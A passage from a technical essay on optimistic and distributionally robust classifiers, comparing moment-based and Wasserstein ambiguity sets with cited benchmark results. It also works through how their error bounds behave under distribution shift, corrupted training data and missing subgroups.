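Nguyen and colleagues compared these rules with four versions of QDA on UCI data, averaging over 100 random splits and choosing radii and penalties by five-fold cross-validation. The table shows percent accuracy on six of the data sets. The ridge version adds a constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix, and the sparse version sets small entries of the inverse to zero.

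| Data set | QDA | Optimistic, divergence | Optimistic, Fisher-Rao | Ridge QDA | Sparse QDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 80.0 | 83.7 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Climate model | 91.8 | 94.6 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| German credit | 71.4 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 75.0 |
| Heart | 81.4 | 83.3 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Housing | 88.5 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Pima diabetes | 74.2 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 74.7 |

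The divergence version beat plain QDA on every data set in the full comparison, by 1.8 points on average. The comparison has 14 rows, but the one labelled "Diabetic" has the same six figures as the Pima row, so there are probably 13 data sets. Optimism accounts for only part of the gain, because the optimistic rules also start from the Ledoit-Wolf estimate of the covariance matrix, which pulls the sample matrix towards a multiple of the identity, while plain QDA uses the sample matrix unchanged. The three regularised versions are a fairer comparison. Against the best of these on each data set, the divergence version was more accurate on seven, less accurate on five and level on one. Its largest gain was 4.6 points, on the housing data, and its largest loss was 1.7 points, on German credit.

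That record is better than it may look, because picking the best of three after seeing the results overstates their performance. Still, a reader who wants a classifier for ordinary data could get most of the benefit by regularising the covariance matrices.

### The predecessor without Gaussians

The other paper, *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* (Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2019), maximises the probability of x over distributions of any shape. It considers three ambiguity sets, and comparing them explains much of the design of the 2020 classifier.

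One option is a Kullback-Leibler ball around the training cases. If the divergence runs from the training distribution to the candidate, the candidate may move mass p from the training cases to a new point x. The divergence is then −log(1−p), so with radius ε the highest possible p is 1 − e^(−ε), whatever x is. A new case therefore gets the same score whether it is in the middle of the class or a thousand units away. Every other divergence of the same family has this defect. The 2020 ball avoids it by comparing only moments, so a case's distance from the mean affects its score.

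The type-1 Wasserstein ball limits the average distance that probability must travel from the training cases. Moving the nearest training cases to x first, then working outwards until the allowance ε is used up, maximises the probability of x. This takes one pass through the n cases once they are sorted by distance. Suppose half of a class is at −1, half at 1, and ε = 0.2. The point 2 is one unit from the nearest cases, so at most 20% of the class can move there. The moment score happens to be the same, since the class has mean 0 and variance 1. Near the data, the score decays much like an exponential kernel, which weights each training case by a function that falls off exponentially with distance. Far away, it decays like ε divided by the distance, more slowly than the moment score.

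The third set is the Chebyshev set, which gives the 2020 score at radius zero. It has no parameter to tune, and Nguyen and colleagues criticise it for missing the tails of the training distribution.

They tested the Wasserstein and moment scores against the exponential kernel on 18 UCI data sets, with ten trials each. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 when the scores rank every positive case above every negative one. The moment score was best on nine data sets, the Wasserstein score on eight and the kernel on one. But the moment score also had larger failures. It reached 81.9 on the climate data, against 93.8 for the kernel, and 83.5 on the sonar data, against 93.9 for the Wasserstein score. On "fourclass", an artificial data set with two features and irregular class shapes, it reached 82.8, while the other two were almost perfect.

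One would expect these losses from a method that reduces a class to its mean and covariance. The wins call for some caution. The Wasserstein and kernel scores were evaluated on a separate test set, but the paper states that for the moment score, which needs no tuning, "all data is used as training set". If this includes the test cases, the moment score was computed partly from the cases used to test it. The effect would be negligible with few features and many cases, but large on data like sonar, where the moment score lost anyway.

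Nguyen and colleagues also study a classifier that assigns probabilities to the classes by balancing prior proportions against the logarithms of these scores. They prove that, with high probability, the optimistic version of this objective does not exceed its true value for the Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein sets, but they do not prove this for the Chebyshev set. The Kullback-Leibler guarantee has the strongest rate, but that set's scores are flat, so we learn little about classification from it. With d > 2 features, the Wasserstein guarantee requires a radius that shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving the radius with 20 features takes about a million times as many cases. The 2020 radius shrinks like 1/n because it only has to cover errors in two moments, not in the whole distribution.

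### Later work

The closest later test concerns worst-case estimation instead of optimistic scores. *A Geometric Unification of Distributionally Robust Covariance Estimators* (2024) estimates each covariance matrix by minimising the worst-case error over a ball around the sample estimate, for several divergences including Kullback-Leibler. It tests the estimates in linear and quadratic discriminant analysis on two UCI data sets, on banknotes and breast cancer, using 100 random permutations of the data and a fifth of the training cases to choose the radius. The robust estimates did at least as well as both the sample covariance matrix and the usual linear shrinkage towards the identity. The best divergence differed between the two data sets.

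With a robust covariance estimate, QDA is still an ordinary quadratic rule, because the estimate is fixed before any new case arrives. The optimistic score instead refits both classes to each new case. A direct comparison would have to use the same divergence, radii and starting estimate for both methods, so that any difference in accuracy came from the refitting.

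## What the guarantees are worth under distribution shift

A classification rule's worst-case error bound holds for new cases if each class's distribution at the time of use belongs to the ambiguity set. Under distribution shift, the population in which the rule is used differs from the one that supplied the training data. Whether this invalidates the bound depends on what has changed.

### A new shape with the same moments

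If a class changes shape but keeps its mean and covariance, the Chebyshev set contains both the old and new distributions, so every bound computed from the exact moments still holds. In the running example, the bounds are 20% per class for the minimax probability machine (MPM), whose boundary is x₁ = 2, and 10.9% for the random cut-off. The actual error can still rise a lot. If class 0 changes from a Gaussian to the two subgroups described earlier, with 14% of its members near 2.36, its error under the MPM rises from 2.3% to 12.4%.

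A class probably rarely changes shape without its mean or covariance changing too. If the smaller subgroup grows from 14% to 20% of class 0, the mean rises to 0.17 and the standard deviation to 1.14. The boundary is then 1.61 standard deviations from the mean, and the bound for the new moments is 28%. The actual error is 17.7%, which is still below the old bound of 20%, but that bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

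### New class proportions

The total error is an average of the two class errors, weighted by the class proportions. If neither class error can exceed 20%, the total error cannot either, so the MPM's bound holds for any class proportions.

The minimum error version loses this protection because it uses the training proportions to place the boundary. Its boundary for equal proportions, x₁ = 2.43, guarantees a total error of at most 19.2%, but the error can reach 23% if class 1 later makes up 90% of the population. The MPM has the better guarantee once class 1's share passes about 59%. If the new proportions are known, recomputing the minimum error boundary moves it to x₁ = 1.10 and lowers the maximum error to 17.4%.

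Random cut-offs behave the same way. The one that minimises the larger class error stays at 10.9%, while the one that minimises the average rises from 10.0% to 12.7%.

In the optimistic score ratio classifier, the training proportions affect the threshold, which the modeller tunes for training accuracy. With Gaussian scores at radius zero, the right threshold is π₀/π₁, so the modeller can correct for a shift from equal classes to nine-tenths class 1 by dividing the threshold by 9. At a positive radius, the tuned threshold has no such formula.

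### Means and covariances that move

In the next table, the boundary stays at x₁ = 2 while the true moments of class 0's first feature change. D is the divergence used by Nguyen and colleagues, measured from the training moments to the new ones.

| Change in class 0 | D | κ | Worst-case error | Error if Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 20.0% | 2.3% |
| Mean moves 0.5 towards class 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 30.8% | 6.7% |
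| Standard deviation grows to 1.5 | 0.26 | 1.33 | 36.0% | 9.1% |
| Both | 0.37 | 1 | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Mean moves 0.5 away from class 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |

If a moment uncertainty set contains the new moments, its bound already accounts for the loss from the shift. For the box-type set with ν = 0.5 and r = 0, the bound is 30.8%, which is exactly what the allowed mean shift alone produces. A divergence ball of radius 0.25 also contains that shift, but its bound is 42.5% because the ball includes mean-covariance pairs in which the mean moves a little and the spread grows, and such shifts were never expected.

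Both sets also assume that the class moves straight towards the boundary. With 20 features, a mean shift of half a standard deviation in a random direction typically has a component of only 0.11 standard deviations perpendicular to the boundary, which raises the worst-case error to about 22%.

The random cut-off's guarantee weakens less in the example. Its error bound for class 0 is the expected value of 0.0641(x₁+0.833)², which is easy to recompute for a new mean and variance. Increasing the class 0 mean of x₁ by 0.5 raises the bound from 10.9% to 17.8%.

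The stated bound no longer holds if the shift moves a class's mean or covariance outside the uncertainty set. If the modeller allowed for a mean shift of ν = 0.5 standard deviations and class 0's mean moves by one, its error can reach 50%, above the stated bound of 30.8%. The formula still gives the correct bound for the new moments, but the modeller does not know them.

### Training data that were wrong from the start

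Corrupted training data have the same effect as a shift, because the estimates describe a population other than the real one. Suppose a recording error puts 5% of class 0's training cases at x₁ = 10. The estimated mean becomes 0.5 and the estimated standard deviation 2.39. The MPM boundary moves to x₁ = 3.49, with a stated bound of 38.9%.

The bound happens to hold for the real classes, because the outliers made class 0 look wider than it is. The harm is to class 1, whose error rises from 2.3% to 10.5% if it is Gaussian.

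Missing cases are more dangerous than extra ones. Take class 0 with its 14% subgroup near 2.36, and suppose the training sample contains nobody from that subgroup. The estimated mean is then −0.38 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the MPM boundary is at 0.45 and the bound on the error is 11.5%. The rule misclassifies the whole subgroup, so the real error in class 0 is 14.2%. No bound computed from the sample could have revealed this. A lender who has never lent to self-employed people has the same problem when they start to apply.

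### Why the sample cannot set the radius

The chi-square radius shrinks as the sample grows, but the size of a distribution shift doesn't depend on the sample size. With two features and 1,000 cases, the radius for 95% coverage is 0.011, while the mean shift in the table has D = 0.25. The radius includes that shift for a class with 44 cases but not for one with 45, regardless of how likely the shift is. The radius for a shift therefore has to be set by judgement.

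Conformal prediction fails in the same way on real images. It outputs a set of labels instead of one, and uses held-out cases to make the set large enough to contain the true label with a chosen probability. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrates such sets on clean photographs and evaluates them on corrupted ones. With added Gaussian noise, the standard method's coverage falls from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the most severe. Versions that allow for a specified amount of shift do better, but the user has to choose that amount, and every method gets worse as the corruption grows.

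If the modeller does want one radius to cover both sampling error and shift, the sum of the two radii is too small. D is roughly a squared distance, so for errors in the mean, the square roots of the radii add. For example, a mean shift of 0.5 has D = 0.25, but two such shifts in the same direction have D = 1. A sampling radius of 0.011 and a shift radius of 0.25 combine to about 0.37, and at that radius the worst-case error at x₁ = 2 is 50%.

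Past shifts are the most natural evidence about future ones. A lender with class means and covariances for eight successive years can compute seven yearly changes and use the largest as a bound on the next. If next year's change comes from the same process, it has a one in eight chance of exceeding that bound. The lender would need 19 past changes for the bound to hold with 95% probability.

Sampling noise also inflates these figures. With 20 features and 1,000 cases a year, two samples from the same population differ by D ≈ 0.46 on average, which would hide the shift in the table. Comparing the years only along the weighted sum that the classifier uses is better, because noise contributes about 0.004 there.

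Unlabelled cases from the new population help with some shifts. If the class moments have not changed, the overall mean gives the class proportions. In the running example, an average x₁ of 5.4 means that class 1 makes up 90% of the cases. But different shifts can produce the same overall mean and covariance matrix. Suppose the overall mean rises from 3 to 3.5 while the variance stays at 11.5. Both classes may have moved 0.5 to the right, perhaps because an instrument was recalibrated, or neither class may have moved and class 1 may now make up seven-twelfths of the population. Under the first shift, class 0's worst-case error at x₁ = 2 is 30.8%, and moving the boundary to 2.5 restores the 20% bound. Under the second, the 20% bound still holds at x₁ = 2, and moving the boundary to 2.5 raises class 1's worst-case error to 24.6%. A histogram might distinguish the two shifts.

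A small labelled sample can bound a rule's error without an ambiguity set. If the rule correctly labels all 59 new members of a class, its error in that class is below 5% with 95% confidence. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies this kind of audit for conformal prediction sets on real shifts, including recordings of human actions performed by new people. It finds that thresholds from the original data do not keep every class near its target coverage, even with a separate threshold for each class. A small labelled audit restores a guarantee but makes the sets larger, and if the audit is too small, the sets have to include every label.

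Without any such evidence, the modeller can work backwards and report how much shift a rule tolerates. If the user would accept an error of at most 40% in class 0, κ must stay above 1.22, so the boundary x₁ = 2 tolerates a mean shift of 0.78 standard deviations. A doctor or a loan officer can consider whether such a shift is plausible, whereas few people have intuitions about a divergence of 0.25.

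### The optimistic rule has coverage but no error bound

The limit theorem of Nguyen and colleagues gives the probability that the ball contains the true moments, but it does not bound how often the optimistic rule chooses the wrong label. No one seems to have published such a bound since.

*Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* (2022) also gives the closest result, a pair of bounds on the error of any fixed rule. A modeller could use them to bound the error of an optimistic rule once its radii and threshold are fixed. The bounds are still guaranteed only if the test population lies in the uncertainty set.

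For scores that allow any shape, equal radii and a threshold of 1, a crude bound is easy to derive. The rule then picks the class with the smaller Mahalanobis distance, as long as the scores are below 1. The two ellipsoids of size κ* touch only at one point, so a misclassified case must be at least κ* standard deviations from its own class mean. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of a class's members from their mean is always d. The share of the class that the rule misclassifies is therefore at most

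d/κ*²

With one feature and κ* = 2, the bound is 25%, not far above the true worst case of 20%. If the class mean moves by half a standard deviation in any direction, the average squared distance rises by 0.25 and the bound becomes 31%. But the bound grows with the number of features, and with 20 features it is useless unless κ* is above 4.5.

When the radii are unequal, the optimistic rule can have a higher worst-case error than the robust MPM. With only the first feature of the running example, and radii of 0 for class 0 and 0.5 for class 1, the optimistic rule assigns x₁ to class 0 between −2.07 and 1.12. By the two-sided bound of Ion and colleagues, its worst-case error on class 0 is about 48%, compared with 45% for the robust MPM with the same radii. The optimistic rule's error is higher because it also assigns values below −2.07 to class 1.

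### Two recent tests

Nguyen and colleagues used random splits of the same data in their experiments, so they did not test performance under distribution shift. Two later studies come closer to doing so, but neither tests the optimistic rule.

*Machine-Learning-Enhanced Entanglement Detection Under Noisy Quantum Measurements* (Mahdian, Babapour-Azar and colleagues, 2025) uses a moment-based classifier to tell entangled quantum states from separable ones. Two particles are entangled if their joint state cannot be built from separate states of each, and separable otherwise. The features are averages of measurements on pairs of quantum bits, and these measurements always contain some error. Like the margin classifier with preset error rates, this one must place each group of states beyond a margin with probability at least α for every distribution with the group's mean and covariance. Only the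 entangled states may violate this requirement, at a penalty.

The simulations used Werner states, which mix a maximally entangled state with pure noise and are entangled when the maximally entangled state's share exceeds one third. With 20% of the data used for training, accuracy was between 99.0% and 99.9% for α from 0.55 to 0.95. With 40% or more, it was at least 99.9%.

These figures are weak evidence for robustness. The abstract mentions measurement errors above 10%, but the results tables vary only α and the share of data used for training, and they include no ordinary classifier for comparison. The training and test cases come from the same simulated data, so there is no distribution shift between them. The task is also easy for any linear method because, without noise, a flat boundary perfectly separates each group of entangled Werner states from the separable ones. The study reports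 an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, but a classifier with 99% accuracy on evenly balanced classes would have an area of at least about 0.98, so the 0.91 probably describes a different setting.

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, test real changes of population, using labelled images from a source population and a few unlabelled images from the target. Their ambiguity set does not use moments. They fit a classifier to each of ten random subsamples of the source data and allow any mixture of the label probabilities that the ten classifiers predict. They also let each target image move a limited distance in a neural network's learned feature space. The final classifier minimises the worst-case loss over these mixtures and movements.

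In one experiment, the source contained photographs of house numbers and the target contained handwritten digits. A model trained on the source alone was right 59.6% of the time. With ten unlabelled target images per digit, the best existing method in the comparison reached 66.8%, and the robust method built on it reached 91.3%.

The other experiment concerns misleading cues. Each data set has four groups, one for each combination of label and cue, such as a bird's type and its background. The source contains three of the groups and the target is the fourth. The table gives percent accuracy on the target.

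| Data set | Source-only training | Robust, tuned with target labels | Robust, tuned without them | Reweighted groups, trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 48.4 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 90.6 |
| CelebA | 35.5 | 85.0 | 76.0 | 89.3 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.9 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 73.1 |

Kim and colleagues chose the two radii using ten labelled target images per class. Without these images, accuracy fell by 4 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA, which is a rough measure of how much it helps to know the size of the shift. On coloured MNIST, where a digit's colour misleads the classifier almost every time, no choice of radius gave an ambiguity set that included anything close to the real shift.

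The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are large but should be interpreted with caution. Each target group has only one label, so a rule that called every bird a waterbird would score 100% on the Waterbirds target group. The comparison also reports accuracy only for the target group, so it doesn't show any loss on the others. Still, the missing subgroup from the earlier example occurs here in real data, and the best remedy was to use labelled cases from that subgroup.

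### Sets that also limit the shape

A modeller can keep the bound low under shift by excluding implausible distribution shapes, if the new population satisfies the same restrictions. The table shows the bound for class 0 under several assumptions, before and after the class mean moves by 0.5.

| Assumption | Bound at κ = 2 | Bound at κ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 30.8% |
| Kurtosis at most 3 | 18.2% | 30.8% |
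| Symmetric | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| Single peak | 8.9% | 13.7% |
| Gaussian | 2.3% | 6.7% |

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised variable, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, work out how much a limit on it tightens the ordinary bound. The two-point distribution that attains the ordinary bound has kurtosis κ² − 1 + 1/κ². This is 3.25 at κ = 2, so a limit of 3 barely rules it out. At κ = 1.5 it is 1.69, so the same limit does not improve the bound. At larger distances the limit helps much more, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1% requires 3.88 standard deviations instead of 9.95. A kurtosis limit therefore tightens the guarantee for classes that are already far from the boundary, but not for those that a shift has brought close.

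The assumption of a single peak is much more valuable. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derive the one-sided bound with limits on financial losses in mind. However, a new subgroup breaks the assumption, and this is the kind of shift a classifier most needs protection from. Partial versions of the assumption exist, such as the condition in *The Value of Including Unimodality Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (2018), which weakens as its parameter α grows and disappears in the limit, leaving the plain moment set. The user must specify both α and the location of the peak, which adds two quantities that may shift.

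Other methods add information from individual records. *Globalized distributionally robust chance-constrained support vector machine based on core sets* (2025) gives each class a moment set and also limits the average distance of the class's points from chosen core regions, which makes the classifier less conservative. This limit comes from the training data, so a shift can violate it, as it can the moment constraints.

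An ambiguity set that only reweights the training cases cannot include a subgroup missing from the sample. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) instead lets both the group proportions and the distribution within each group change, so its set can include cases unlike any in training.

A Wasserstein ball around the records also allows new cases, and it can allow wrong labels. Chen and Xie, in *Distributionally Robust Universal Classification*, assign a distance to moving a case or changing its label, and limit the average distance an adversary can use. For a fixed rule, the adversary first changes the cases that need the least distance to become errors, and the worst-case error is the share of cases that are errors when the limit is reached. If the limit is at least the distance assigned to a label change, the adversary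 can make any rule wrong on every case by changing labels, so the worst-case error is 100%.

In the running example, suppose the two classes are equally common and the records look Gaussian. Moving all of class 0 by 0.5 is an average shift of 0.25 over the population. For a Wasserstein ball that allows this average shift and effectively rules out relabelling, the worst-case error at x₁ = 2 is about 25%. The moment bounds after the same shift are 30.8% for class 0 and 20% for class 1, which also average about 25%. The Wasserstein bound is therefore no lower here, even though it uses every record. It covers every shift of the same average size, in either class, while the moment bound covers every shape of the class distributions but only this one shift.
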